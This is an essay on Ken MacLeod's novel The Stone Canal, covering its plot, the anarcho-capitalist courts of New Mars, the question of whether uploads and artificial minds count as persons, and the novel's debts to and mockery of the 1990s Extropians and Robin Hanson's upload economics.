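# Ken MacLeod's The Stone Canal: uploaded minds, robots and the rights of machines

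## What is The Stone Canal, and what happens in it?

*The Stone Canal* (1996) is a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. Half of it is set on Earth, starting among student radicals in Glasgow in 1975. The other half is set on New Mars, a planet on the far side of a wormhole, where people buy law and policing on the market, the dead can come back in new bodies, and thinking machines are property. Both halves follow Jonathan Wilde, who exists in more than one version by the end.

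MacLeod comes from Stornoway in the Western Isles. He took a zoology degree at Glasgow University in 1976, according to Locus' *Ken MacLeod* (2000), then studied biomechanics and later worked as a computer programmer. The novel's title draws on his zoology. A stone canal is a tube in a starfish's body that carries sea water inward, and several places on New Mars have similar names.

Reason's 2000 interview, *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, describes MacLeod as an active Trotskyist in the 1970s and early 1980s (a follower of Leon Trotsky, the Bolshevik who became Stalin's chief rival) who then spent some time in the British Communist Party. At some point he also became interested in critiques of economic planning. The one that stayed with him came from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. As MacLeod (2008) explains in *The Star Fraction*, an introduction to his first novel, Mises argued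 that without private property there is no exchange and therefore no prices, and that without prices nobody can tell which projects are worthwhile. MacLeod also took Marx's theory of history seriously and thought both men could be right, asking in the same introduction, "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?"

That worry drives the four Fall Revolution novels. MacLeod published *The Star Fraction* in 1995 and *The Stone Canal* a year later, then *The Cassini Division* in 1998 and *The Sky Road* in 1999. He says people can read them in any order, and the last two describe alternative futures. Reactor notes that *The Cassini Division* came out first in the United States.

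*The Stone Canal* won the 1998 Prometheus Award for best novel, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to science fiction friendly to individual freedom. *Identity, anarchy, robots with rights and space colonization* (Grossberg, 2020), the society's own appreciation of the novel, highlights the free market on New Mars and the possibility of robots with individual rights. The prize is weak evidence of MacLeod's opinions. He told *Reason* in 2000 that he was more libertarian than socialist, but in *Response*, a set of replies to his critics, he says that in practice he supports a very moderate social democracy (MacLeod, 2015).

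### Four ideas behind the plot

An *upload* is a mind copied from a human brain and run on a computer or in a machine body. In the novel, someone can also grow a clone and put a recorded mind into it. People therefore make backups of themselves, which Markus (2010), in a reader's review titled *The Stone Canal*, would happily do too. A person revived from a backup has no memory of the time between the recording and their death.

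The *Singularity* is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans make further change too fast to foresee. The idea in this form owes most to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer. If minds cleverer than ours can build minds cleverer still, people living before the Singularity cannot picture what comes after it. The review page *Ken MacLeod* (2000) describes it as humanity "becoming something we can't even imagine".

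The *Extropians* were a real, mostly libertarian movement, prominent in the 1990s, that hoped for life extension, uploading and unlimited growth. They belonged to the wider transhumanist movement, whose followers want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. MacLeod told Winter (2014), in *Turbulent Years Ahead*, that the Extropians inspired his posthumans.

*Anarcho-capitalism* is a proposed society without a state, in which people buy law, courts and protection on the market. They hire protection companies as police and take disputes to private arbitrators. MacLeod took the institutions of his fictional anarchies from the American writers David Friedman, Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick. He says he mixed them with his own labour, a joking reference to John Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them.

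### From Glasgow to New Mars

In 1975 Wilde is a graduate student at Glasgow University and a libertarian. His best friend, David Reid, is a Trotskyist with, in Wilde's words, "a prickly independence of mind". Wilde exploits this by signing Reid up for every libertarian magazine and mailing list he can find, as Olson recounts in a review of the novel for the New England Science Fiction Association. Reid cannot leave a political argument unread, and he eventually abandons Trotsky for Ayn Rand, the novelist of uncompromising capitalism. The episode is partly autobiographical. MacLeod came across Mises's argument in the 1970s and puzzled over it for years, and he says Reid's experience was his own in this respect, except that nobody had arranged it for him.

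The two men also compete over a woman, Annette. Reid goes out with her first. After they break up, she starts seeing Wilde and eventually marries him, with consequences that last beyond the natural lifespans of all three.

The Earth chapters cover about eighty years. Wilde starts a space-souvenir business that grows into a large company involved in many space ventures. Reid builds a high-tech firm that can grow no further in the political climate of the day, so he hires Wilde to help change it, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Stone Canal* (2000). *Books : reviews*, a reader's site, lists the results in a 1998 notice: Wilde helps to bring about a libertarian Britain, founds Norlonto, an anarchist enclave in north London, and "possibly causes World War Three". In MacLeod's chronology, that war is short and takes place in the 2020s. It leaves the United States and the United Nations dominating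 a world broken into small states, and the Fall Revolution of the late 2040s is an attempt to end that dominance.

In these years, the International Scientific and Technical Workers' Republic is a small state in Kazakhstan with nuclear weapons and little else to sell. It cannot legally sell the weapons, so it sells deterrence. Farrell (2015), in *Rationalism and the True Knowledge*, explains that customers buy an option to call in a nuclear strike on anyone who uses nuclear weapons against them and fails to pay full compensation. Since very few customers will ever exercise the option, a handful of warheads can back many contracts, just as a bank can promise its depositors more cash than it keeps in the vault. Farrell, a political scientist, doubts that MacLeod thinks this would work. He takes it as a joke about banking as well as deterrence, since fractional reserve banking also depends on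 the customers not all turning up at once. Wilde describes the contract from the customer's side, and Tor Publishing Group's *The Stone Canal* accordingly introduces him as an anarchist with a nuclear capability whom people accused of losing the Third World War.

Wilde is shot in a border skirmish in Kazakhstan and bleeds to death while Reid looks on. He blames Reid, and the reader gradually learns that he is right to.

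Wilde then wakes up as an upload in a robot body, in space near Jupiter, about fifty years later by the reckoning of Kirkus Reviews' *The Stone Canal*. Reid had become one of the leaders of a movement that planned to abandon Earth and live in space as uploads, and part of that movement has gone much further than the rest. Its members live in "macros", blobs of microscopic machines that run millions of uploaded minds, each thinking thousands of times faster than a human being. These minds want a wormhole, and Wilde and others like him build it as slave labour, with Reid as their boss. The workers get slaves of their own, artificial women supplied for sex, and Wilde's becomes his permanent companion. In a mostly unfavourable review, *The Stone Canal, by Ken MacLeod*, Allbery (2023) accepts that MacLeod disapproves of the arrangement but is uncomfortable with how well it works out for Wilde.

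The minds in the macros are the fast folk, the posthumans of the series. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (43)*, calls them "uploaded human intelligences" and credits them with the wormhole, the project that the macros direct in Kirkus Reviews' summary. SF Encyclopedia's *MacLeod, Ken* places the fast folk on Jupiter, where Kirkus Reviews leaves the last of the macros. Publishers Weekly can't be right to describe them as nanotech machines that do the real labour on New Mars while humans live off it. Olson has the posthumans enslaving the others, which reverses that relation. Publishers Weekly has probably confused the fast folk with the ordinary robots that the New Martians own. The difference matters for everything that follows in the series because the fast folk descend from people who chose to stop being human.

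The macros' first civilisation soon destroys itself, leaving survivors only on Jupiter. The workers escape through the wormhole and establish New Mars on the other side.

New Mars has one city, Ship City, and much of it is empty. The settlers used nanotechnology to build far more than they needed and left the rest to an ecology of wild machines, where hunters now go for spare parts. A group of self-aware robots with a religion also lives out there. There is no state. Anyone with a recent backup and a clone waiting can come back from death. Machines may be as intelligent as people, but people own them, and only a faction called the Abolitionists objects. Reid is probably the richest man on the planet. Kirkus Reviews calls him its "gangster-in-chief", while Allbery complains that New Mars has no strongman ruler when its history ought to have produced one. Both descriptions are partly right,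 since Reid's power comes from what he owns and an anarchy has no office for him to hold.

The main action on New Mars begins when a young man wakes in a remote spot beside a canal, next to a robot that says it made him. He remembers being Jonathan Wilde and he remembers dying. The robot, Jay-Dub, walks him to Ship City. He does not know at first that Jay-Dub, whose name is roughly "J. W." said aloud, is also Wilde, the same upload that worked on the wormhole, still in its hardware body. Jay-Dub has grown a clone of Wilde's original body and given it Wilde's memories up to his death. The two Wildes therefore share a life on Earth but nothing after it, and the younger one isn't sure that the name belongs to him. "The way I see it, I'm not Jon Wilde," he says, in a passage that Falkowitz (2009) quotes in *Fractions*.

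Meanwhile Dee Model has run away from Reid. She is an artificial mind in a human body cloned from Annette's, and Reid has been keeping her for sex. Jay-Dub had a part in freeing her. She is hiding in a bar, talking to an Abolitionist named Tamara, when the new Wilde walks in and recognises his wife. Dee and Tamara leave by the back and escape down the canal in a boat. They make for Circle Square, a quarter Tamara describes as full of bad artists, freethinking machines and "anarchists arguing about what to do in an anarchy". There the Abolitionists protect Dee and help her argue in law that she belongs to nobody, which sets them against Reid and the system of property he lives by.

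The novel ends with Jay-Dub, the older Wilde, going back through the wormhole towards Earth and arriving in a Solar System that socialists now run. The homecoming is awkward for him because he has spent his entire life certain that his socialist parents were wrong. *The Cassini Division* continues the story.

### How MacLeod tells it

The novel doesn't tell this story in chronological order. The first chapter is the waking by the canal, the second is set in Glasgow in 1975, and the chapters continue to alternate. Wilde narrates the Earth story in the first person, while the New Mars story is told in the third. Walton (2015), in *Helical Construction in the Work of Ken MacLeod*, calls this structure a helix. Everything in the Earth story happens before anything in the New Mars story, but the reader follows both together, so each keeps revealing or complicating parts of the other. The first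 line of the book reveals that Wilde died, and the reader has yet to learn how, where and why. Walton, a novelist, recalls the jolt of meeting a man on another planet in the far future and then, a chapter later, finding him in a student bar talking about the Singularity.

Because minds can be copied, the Earth story continues past Wilde's death, where it could have ended by joining up with the man by the canal. Wilde keeps narrating in the first person as the robot Jay-Dub, through Jupiter and the wormhole, until his story catches up with the New Mars story and overtakes it. The narrator of the book's earliest events therefore also narrates its latest. This gives the robot a better claim than the young man by the canal to be the continuation of the student in the bar, or at least a longer memory, although the reader has been assuming that the young man was that continuation.

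A drawback of this structure is that nearly all of the material linking Earth to New Mars comes in the last sixty pages. Allbery found those pages engrossing and much preferred them to the 270 before them. Olson, who liked the book much more, considers the same section one of the best depictions he has seen of a society near a singularity.

MacLeod agrees with Walton that Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*, which alternates in a similar way, probably gave him the idea. He had also helped his friend Iain Banks rescue an early draft of *Use of Weapons*, which had its climax in the middle, by suggesting that Banks run the present-day story forwards and the flashbacks backwards. MacLeod had finished *The Star Fraction* with no plan for a sequel when he noticed that Wilde, a minor character in his nineties in the 2040s, must have been born about the same time as MacLeod himself. If Wilde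 were real, he would be alive now, with a past much like MacLeod's. He might even have been at Glasgow in the 1970s, and MacLeod still had his own notes and diaries from those years.

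## Who counts as a person on New Mars?

In the novel, New Mars is an anarchy by default because nobody bothered to set up a government, and the neighbours would never have tolerated one. Dee Model gets her legal help in Ship City from Invisible Hand Legal Services, whose name plays on Adam Smith's phrase for the workings of the market. Its office is a rusty box like a vending machine, wedged between two market stalls, with a voice like God's in an old film.

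A policy with Invisible Hand covers both bodyguards and lawsuits. When Reid's repossession men corner Dee at a dance, she calls for help, the firm announces that a client is under threat, and people and robots in the crowd throw the men out. The next day the young Wilde gets similar help, though he isn't a customer. A machine ties up his pursuers, suggests that a payment would be courteous, and offers him ten weeks' cover for twenty grams of gold.

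Lawsuits work by agreement. Someone with a complaint sends a challenge to the defendant's firm, or to every firm if he doesn't know which one it is. In Dee's case, the defending side proposes a court from a list and Reid accepts it. The attempts to seize her have to stop while the case is open. Most people have a good reason to turn up, because a defendant who won't answer, or who turns down every acceptable court, can expect the accuser's men to keep coming after him.

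Of the three writers behind these institutions, MacLeod acknowledges Friedman in the book, and the novel's first part shares its title with Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*. Friedman argued that protection firms would agree on arbitrators in advance because fighting is expensive, and that courts would compete to offer the law their customers wanted. Rothbard wanted every court to apply one libertarian code, based on the principle that each person owns himself. Nozick expected one firm to become dominant and turn into a minimal state. Ship City looks closest to Friedman's version.

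Property rights, courts and the market for law on New Mars all assume that we already know who counts as a person. Property rights are "what people agree to let people do with things", which doesn't settle whether Dee is a person or a thing. A court can't easily settle it either, because its authority comes from the consent of the parties, and a thing can't consent. If courts supply whatever law their customers will pay for, the problem is worse, because those customers own the machines. MacLeod (2021), in *Kamienny Kanał*, the Polish edition of the novel, calls the divide between human and machine the unwritten law that supports all the others. He asks what happens to the things that don't agree, and who you become if you are one of them.

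The divide affects how Reid's men work. They needed only Dee's picture to go after her, but Reid tells them he would have needed a warrant to pull in a man on suspicion.

### Dee's claim to own herself

Dee knows that in law she is "a decerebrate clone manipulated by a computer", and that the law treats both the clone and the computer as objects. Most of her brain is artificial. Her mind consists of programs that she switches between, such as Secretary, Sex and Self, and a supervisor called Sys keeps them together as one personality.

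Reid can trace Dee's awakening to a call his office receives about two weeks before she escapes. An old man in a truck says he has a wrong number, while interference on the screen carries code instructing Dee to load more software. Over the following days she adds Scientist, Soldier, Spy and others, far more than Reid meant her to have, until there is enough in her head for her to see herself as the one using it all. According to the narrator, she was no less conscious before this, but she was simpler and did as she was told.

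Reid also had her built to like her position. She tells Ax, who lives with Tamara, that Reid didn't mistreat her and that she didn't mind the work or the sex, but she did mind being a slave. So she patched her own programs to cut Self off from the hard-wired enjoyment of serving, and walked out.

That evening Tamara takes Dee to Invisible Hand, which scans her palms and eyes and registers "an autonomy claim for an abandoned machine". Dee has in fact just run away from an owner who badly wants her back. But the phrase fits a law built around property, because it lets her start as a thing without an owner and then claim herself.

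Reid rings Tamara the next morning to say that she has one of his machines. Tamara answers that she possesses nobody and that Dee claims to own herself. Reid says Dee isn't intelligent enough to claim that, and that the legal program that took her claim couldn't pass a Turing test, let alone administer one. (To pass the test, a machine has to be taken for a human being in typed conversation.) When Tamara offers human witnesses, Reid falls back on the earlier phone call. He argues that somebody hacked Dee, so her wish for freedom did not develop on its own, and that it wouldn't matter if it had.

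Reid and Tamara Hunter agree on a judge, Eon Talgarth of the Court of the Fifth Quarter. Tamara proposes him without much hope, and Reid accepts so fast that she asks him to confirm it. Talgarth already has a connection to the people involved, having compiled a dossier for a critical biography of Jonathan Wilde. The case sets Reid against Tamara and her allies, and Dee is the object of the dispute. A ruling for Tamara would stop Reid from taking Dee back, and the next runaway could cite it, though other litigants could still choose a judge who disagreed.

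The Abolitionists have waited a long time for a case like this, because machines rarely free themselves. They sell a newspaper in bars, mostly to uninterested customers, and have persuaded a few owners to free their machines. They hold that a machine equivalent to a human has a human's rights, but they still have to decide which machines qualify. At the dance Dee spends a long time listening to a spidery robot that can think and talk about nothing but murals, and Tamara warns her that it is "not human equivalent". "I've talked to worse men," says Dee. Tamara also concedes that one worry about freeing machines, concerning the fast folk and the dead, is intelligent, but she thinks the stupid worries are the bigger problem.

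Reid's best argument is that Dee was hacked. If a thief broke into a car's software and made it drive away, nobody would say the car had decided to leave. Jay-Dub, itself a machine, talks about Dee in much the same way, saying that she is a sex toy and that if Reid's men catch her, they will only be correcting a programming error.

This argument also works against Reid, because he put things in Dee's head too, including her pleasure in serving him. If a planted wish isn't really hers, neither was her contentment, and Reid can't claim that she was happy where she was. Humans also get most of their wishes from elsewhere, including genes, parents and advertising, and nobody thinks this makes them property. The code instructed Dee to load software, but she says leaving was her own idea. She could be mistaken, since two of her programs, Stores and Secrets, are still locked to her and she doesn't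 know what they contain.

Whether Dee feels anything is a harder question. A sceptic can say that a program might produce every word she speaks without feeling anything, and the heroine of *The Cassini Division* believes something like this about all machines. The best-known version of this doubt is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, so people outside wrongly think he understands the language. MacLeod says he hinted in *The Star Fraction* that Searle's case against artificial intelligence might be connected with the case against socialist planning. A planning office also takes in slips of paper, processes them by rule and sends out others, and nobody in it need know what is happening in the real economy. MacLeod leaves it to others to decide whether the comparison is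 sound.

Tamara's side can reply that nobody sees directly into anyone else's mind. People in Ship City judge other humans by their behaviour, as they do the talking apes who tend bar and sell fish there, so they need a reason to demand more from Dee. This seems right, but it shows only that Dee deserves the benefit of the doubt. The novel removes the doubt by putting the reader inside her head, which no court could do. Dee is vain about her jokes and hurt when people are surprised by them, and she dreams in instalments about a kidnapped senator's daughter. MacLeod points out that every character whose mind the reader enters is or has been a machine. The device is effective, but readers who finish the book sure that Dee is conscious are relying on the author's word.

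Dee also suggests that her urge to learn may have come from her animal body, or from what is left of a biological brain. Ax tells her to leave that argument to the other side. He has a point, because if her flesh is what makes her a person, no robot in the city can qualify as one.

### Two men with one past

The robot Jay-Dub remembers an entire human life but has no more rights than Dee. The morning after the young Wilde wakes, he tests the robot with questions that only Wilde could answer, such as where he hid his pistol (in the shower) and what he last decided (to give up smoking). When it answers correctly, he tells it that it can go on keeping that promise, and buys a packet of cigarettes.

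He means this fairly seriously. "Similarity, no matter how exact, is not identity," he says. "Continuity is." He thinks of himself as a new man who happens to have Wilde's memories, and if anyone has inherited Wilde's promises and quarrels, it is the robot. Even the robot's claim is open to doubt, because Reid's people scanned Wilde's brain as he died in 2046, but the recording did not run until 2093, on a computer near Jupiter. By a strict enough standard of continuity, nobody has been Wilde since he died in Kazakhstan.

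People on New Mars come back from backups and carry on with their lives, which makes sense only if a copy is the same person. Jay-Dub says everything that matters about the place follows from that assumption, and therefore proposes that the young Wilde sue Reid for murdering him.

If the judge decides that a copy is the same person, the young man is Wilde and can take over Wilde's grievance, but Reid can reply that his victim is alive and standing in court. The same ruling would also make a construction machine Jonathan Wilde. If the judge decides instead that a copy is somebody else, Wilde is dead and Reid may well have murdered him, but the young man is a stranger with no standing to complain. Everyone on New Mars who has ever been restored from a backup would also lose their claim to the money in their bank account. Wilde sees the problem at once and compares it to a koan, a Zen riddle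 with no right answer.

A sensible judge might try to avoid deciding which Wilde is the real one by treating the killing as a wrong even if a copy survives. The scan preserved almost all of Wilde's memories, but he lost the rest of his life with Annette and woke up to forced labour. Most victims would also lose their memories of everything since their last backup. Such a ruling would punish Reid, which is half of what Jay-Dub wants, but it would leave the robot's legal status unchanged.

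Property passes from one Wilde to the other by paperwork. Jay-Dub had an account with Invisible Hand under both its names. At a bank, the robot endorsed the account to the young man and seems to have offered itself as security for his spending money. Reid then charges Jonathan Wilde as the owner of the robot that corrupted Dee. The young man therefore has to answer for something his robot did before he woke up, and the robot is both his maker and, by its own account, what is left of him. Reid contradicts himself that same morning by telling his men not to worry about a warrant for Wilde, because Wilde is dead.

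Grossberg counts identity and ownership among the most basic questions for a libertarian, and the novel's answers make an odd list.

| Mind | What does the thinking | Standing in Ship City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revived human, such as the young Wilde | A cloned brain | Can own property and go to court |
| Ape with boosted intelligence | A living brain | Has rights that courts recognise |
| Upload in a machine body, such as Jay-Dub | A computer | Property |
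| Dee Model | A mostly artificial brain in a cloned body | Property, unless her claim succeeds |
| Robot built from scratch | A computer | Property |

The list seems to follow the rule that a living brain has to do the thinking. Intelligence doesn't explain the list, and neither does belonging to the human species or having a human body. Jay-Dub complains that every "jumped-up monkey" on the quay has rights while it remains *instrumentum vocale*, a tool that talks, which is how the Romans classed a slave. It adds that "human equivalent" is a marketing term. The living-brain rule is awkward for people who rely on backups, because they expect to be the same person after being restored from a recording that has no living brain.

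### Would New Mars work?

All of this depends on Reid's willingness to go to court, which brings back Allbery's complaint about the missing strongman. Allbery argues that rule by corporations would have been just as natural an outcome, and that MacLeod's eventual explanation isn't remotely believable. Events in the book partly support this. Reid is correct and even charming with Tamara, but his men also snatch Jay-Dub off the street with a crane and chase Wilde into a crowd. According to the narrator, people hold back mostly because of what the neighbours would say. That might restrain a shopkeeper, but it is harder to believe that it would restrain the richest man on the planet, who has hired gunmen and a grudge.

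Allbery's unease about Meg is more damaging to the argument about personhood. Meg is an artificial woman who starts as Wilde's sex slave and becomes his loyal companion, a turn that reminds Allbery of a Robert Heinlein novel. When Dee says she enjoyed serving Reid, the book treats her enjoyment as something built into her that she had to escape. It should treat Meg's devotion with the same suspicion, because otherwise Wilde gets to keep the sort of arrangement that makes Reid a villain.

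People in such a society might also become slaves by contract, not only by manufacture. Matt, a reader commenting under MacLeod's replies to his critics, mocked anarcho-capitalists in general for trusting that nobody would be debased enough to make slave contracts. MacLeod's sources disagree about whether such contracts are valid. Nozick accepted that a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery, while Rothbard held that no such contract could bind anyone, because a person cannot hand over his will. Rothbard's view would help Dee a lot, if a court agreed that she has a will. It does less for Ax, who once let other people use his body because he needed the money. He hated it, and some of them knew that but thought his agreement made it all right. People in Ship City already trade in labour loans and organ mortgages, so slave contracts would not be a big change.

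Another reader had taken New Mars for a satire of Texas, and a third thought that it treated children too kindly and that the lack of a safety net should cause more trouble. MacLeod told them that it was neither a satire nor "an entirely serious attempt at a libertaria". He had not made its institutions proof against every objection, including his own, and had probably taken some of them from pamphlets he came across, to add colour. This is a reasonable answer to Allbery on strongmen, but it has less bearing on Dee, because her problem would arise even if New Mars worked perfectly.

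MacLeod tends to apply market principles further than their supporters would. The clearest example is the Kazakh trade in nuclear deterrence, which treats nuclear protection as a service like any other protection. In a passage that Farrell quotes in Washington Monthly, Wilde argues that anyone who wanted to hire the missiles for a first strike would have to outbid all the deterrence customers together, and that building or stealing a bomb would be cheaper. Rogue submarine commanders then start to compete by selling shares in their plutonium. MacLeod thinks the idea of fractional reserve banking behind the scheme came from Rothbard, who regarded the practice as fraud. With Dee, MacLeod extends the principle of self-ownership to something that someone else had built.

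### Robots that buy themselves

Twenty years after *The Stone Canal*, MacLeod returned to the legal position of robots in *The Corporation Wars*, a trilogy that ended with *Emergence* in 2017. *Russell Letson Reviews The Corporation Wars* describes robots preparing a planetary system 24 light years from Earth for human settlers, under artificial intelligences known as the Direction. The Direction does not allow robots to become self-aware. When some of them do, it sends an army of dead war criminals, revived from recordings and loaded into fighting machines, to suppress them.

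The robots are property, as they would be in Ship City, but the Direction's law treats corporations as persons. Because the accounts list self-aware robots as malfunctioning and of low value, the robots can set up shell companies and buy themselves as scrap. Each robot's corporation then owns the robot's body and everything it produces, including thoughts, while the subsidiaries litigate the details at computer speed. Dee's claim as an "abandoned machine" was a cruder version of the same trick. A senior robot admits that the arrangement is sad and that they would rather be persons in their own right, but it is the best they can do for now. Some of the dead soldiers later break with the Direction and use a variation on the robots' scheme to face it on more equal legal terms.

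## What does the novel take from the Extropians, and what does it mock?

Wilde and the dead soldiers of *The Corporation Wars* come back from recordings, as many Extropians of the 1990s seriously hoped to do. MacLeod has named the movement as the inspiration for his posthumans. He may have picked up its ideas from arguments as much as from print. Andrew Leonard, who interviewed him for Salon in 1999, looked up his online posts and found that he posted most often in a science fiction newsgroup, then a Trotskyist one and, a little further down the list, one for arguing about libertarianism.

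### What the Extropians believed

The movement grew up around a magazine, *Extropy*, which ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index. Its founder and editor was Max More, a British-born philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The year before *The Stone Canal* came out, The Observer (1995) reported in a cover story that Extropians had their own T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!"

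Max More set out the doctrine in his *Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. By 1993 there were five principles. Boundless Expansion meant more intelligence, longer lives and no permanent limits, on Earth or off it. Self-Transformation meant improving your own mind and body, and Intelligent Technology was the means. Dynamic Optimism was the attitude More recommended. Spontaneous Order, a term he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, was a preference for unplanned arrangements, such as markets, over central control. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) describes the mixture as Ayn Rand's hostility to the state combined with Nietzsche's contempt for ordinary morality. More compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's superman, but promised that his would "exude benevolence".

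For an account of uploading, Extropians could turn to the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Extropy* reviewed his book *Mind Children* (1988) in its second issue. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient then presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and if they can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern, so whatever carries on the pattern is the same person. He also expected machines to go on improving themselves without us. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes his prediction that when this happens, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

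Vernor Vinge supplied the date for the singularity in a talk at a NASA symposium, published as *Technological Singularity* (1993). He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and attributed it to machines or people with greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge was gloomier than the Extropians who read him, and he counted human extinction among the possible results.

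These writings show what Extropians were reading in the years before the novel, but not whether MacLeod was reading the same things. The resemblances that follow may simply come from ideas in circulation at the time.

### Copies that have to work

*Extropy* also published a careful attempt to work out the economics of uploading. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design intelligent machines.

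Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether she has copies. If somebody offers to pay for one, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can practise law from its first day, so it may earn much more than it costs to run. If so, she would agree even if it had to start life in debt for its own brain and body. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until lawyers' wages have fallen to the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her. Investors speed this up by lending to people with the most "extreme and pliable values", since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson thought that total wealth would still rise and that almost everyone could gain, for instance by owning shares in the firms that make the loans.

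MacLeod accepts most of the engineering in this picture but removes the consent. In Hanson's example, somebody decides before a copy is made that its life would be worth living. Reid's people don't ask Wilde before recording him or putting him to work, and because he runs on somebody else's computer, he can't easily resign. He also goes straight from dying to the job, without the comfort of Moravec's button.

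The sequel gives a more violent account of how the workforce came about. In Hanson's (2000) summary, *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, the settlers in space split into a faction that wanted to help Earth and another, the Outwarders, that wanted to conquer the universe. The Outwarders seized the resources, killed many of their rivals and uploaded others as slaves, then made millions of copies to do the dirty work.

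The Extropians had recognized this danger. In his 1994 article, Hanson warns that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could turn it into millions and use torture to make them all work. He suggests that uploads might prefer to live in physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct. He also advises against treating uploads as property, arguing that sharply segregated classes are the ones that rebel. The settlers of New Mars ignore this advice, though they have better reason than most to take it. They are, in Grossberg's phrase, "anarcho-capitalist escaped slaves", and they went on to own machines as intelligent as themselves.

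The novel differs from Hanson in emphasis. He treats stolen minds as a marginal crime in a working market, something like software piracy, while in *The Stone Canal* forced labour builds the wormhole that makes the market possible.

The circle was also small enough that MacLeod could have come across these ideas without reading the magazine. Hanson thanks Moravec, More and Vinge for comments on his drafts, and David Friedman for earlier discussions. Friedman's version of anarcho-capitalism lies behind the courts of Ship City.

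### Space, markets and immortality

Some Extropians thought they would be free only when they had left Earth and its governments behind. MacLeod gives them this future: Reid's movement gets into space, the wormhole works, and the people on the other side live without a state for generations. Hanson noticed that the anarcho-capitalists of *The Cassini Division* live in a place that is "culturally backward and unsophisticated" but not terrible. This portrayal was fairly generous to a movement used to novelists who treat free markets as villainy.

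The novel mocks the Extropians through its choice of oppressors. Extropians expected the state to be the main obstacle to a free life, but Wilde is no freer near Jupiter, where there is no state. His boss is an old friend who reads Ayn Rand, and above the boss are minds that have improved themselves as More recommended.

Immortality also comes true in the novel, for a price. In 1994 Hanson described backups as "near immortality for those who could afford it", and his last clause could describe Ship City.

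### Minds that improve themselves

Hanson had also worked out what a fast mind would need. A body 260 times shorter than a person's can move its limbs about 260 times as quickly, so a mind running 260 times faster than ours would feel at home in a body 7 millimetres tall. Its brain would use about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air like Tinkerbell. Such people might live under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. He thought the faster uploads might seem like gods to the rest. He also worried, though he did not develop the idea, that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience an upload might go mad in some way nobody yet knows about.

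The minds in MacLeod's macros run much faster than that. Even at a thousand times human speed, they would live through three centuries and reach Hanson's limit in less than four months, which fits the macros' quick collapse in the novel. The sequel gives more of the cause. Its fast folk can live in any world they make, and they lose interest in the physical world that contains their hardware. Hanson describes them as stuck in "virtual reality navel-gazing", and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, in a line that Molloy (2000) quoted on the Extropians' mailing list, describes them as "trapped in psychotic virtual realities".

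The novel mocks the Extropians most sharply here, because Self-Transformation has no obvious stopping point. If you can rewrite what you want, you may end up wanting something useless and no longer be the person who might have objected. Hanson's answer in 1994 was that competition would eliminate such minds, since those who waste their time can't afford more copies. In the novel, slaves do the macros' work, which removes most of that competitive pressure.

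MacLeod may not think that all such minds must fail. Broderick remembered the bad uploads as "a kind of botched first pass". Another member of the list, Andrew Lias, reported that MacLeod had named only one intentional moral in *The Cassini Division*, that posthumans should finish upgrading before they turn aggressive. Hanson wondered what finishing could mean. The remark is second-hand and sounds like a joke, but it attributes the failure to bad timing and does not criticize the ambition.

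The fast folk's failure also helps MacLeod as a novelist. Vinge had pointed out that science fiction writers kept getting stuck when they tried to imagine what came after the Singularity. MacLeod avoids this problem by telling the story from the building site, where Wilde sees the fast folk from outside, as a labourer sees the owners. They collapse early enough that MacLeod never has to explain what they were thinking.

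### What the Extropians made of it

Hanson read *The Cassini Division* in 2000 and told the list that "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book". In his summary, uploading, wormholes and anarcho-capitalism all work in the novel as Extropians said they would, but selfishness ruins everything. Hanson compared the portrait to the Ferengi, the greedy traders of *Star Trek*, and conceded that the stereotype had some basis, since outsiders did find people on the list less sexy and more selfish than average. But he thought the plot was fantasy, because large coalitions control anything powerful enough to matter, and a few nerds with a laboratory would never take over the world.

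Broderick (2000), replying to Hanson, doubted that MacLeod's novels follow any consistent line. He had already pointed out that an AI narrates *The Stone Canal*. Hanson answered that the good machines in both books seemed to be those that keep human form, surroundings, speed and habits of thought. He was relying on Broderick's description of *The Stone Canal*, and Jay-Dub is an awkward case for his reading because it has the body of a construction machine but is still recognisably Wilde, down to the promise about cigarettes. Hanson's reading holds up if it gives less weight to shape, which seems to matter much less to MacLeod than speed and habits of thought.

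Other Extropians simply enjoyed the books. In November 1999 a member called Anders, almost certainly the Swedish Extropian Anders Sandberg, had read *The Star Fraction* and *The Stone Canal* and was trying to borrow the next one. Broderick (1999) called MacLeod's science fiction "wonderful, detailed, almost without precedent". When somebody posted unfinished verses about the canal that leads "from Ship City to the dead gods' bones", Sandberg said they sounded like something Wilde might have written.

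Sandberg later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he wrote about brain emulation and the risks of AI. Hanson expanded his article into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The two men are the closest links between the novel and later research on machine minds, but there is no sign that either took an argument from it. There is very little evidence that AI safety writers in general used *The Stone Canal*. The clearest scholarly debt is in political science, where Farrell says an old paper of his on power and trust mentions MacLeod.

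### The Rapture for nerds

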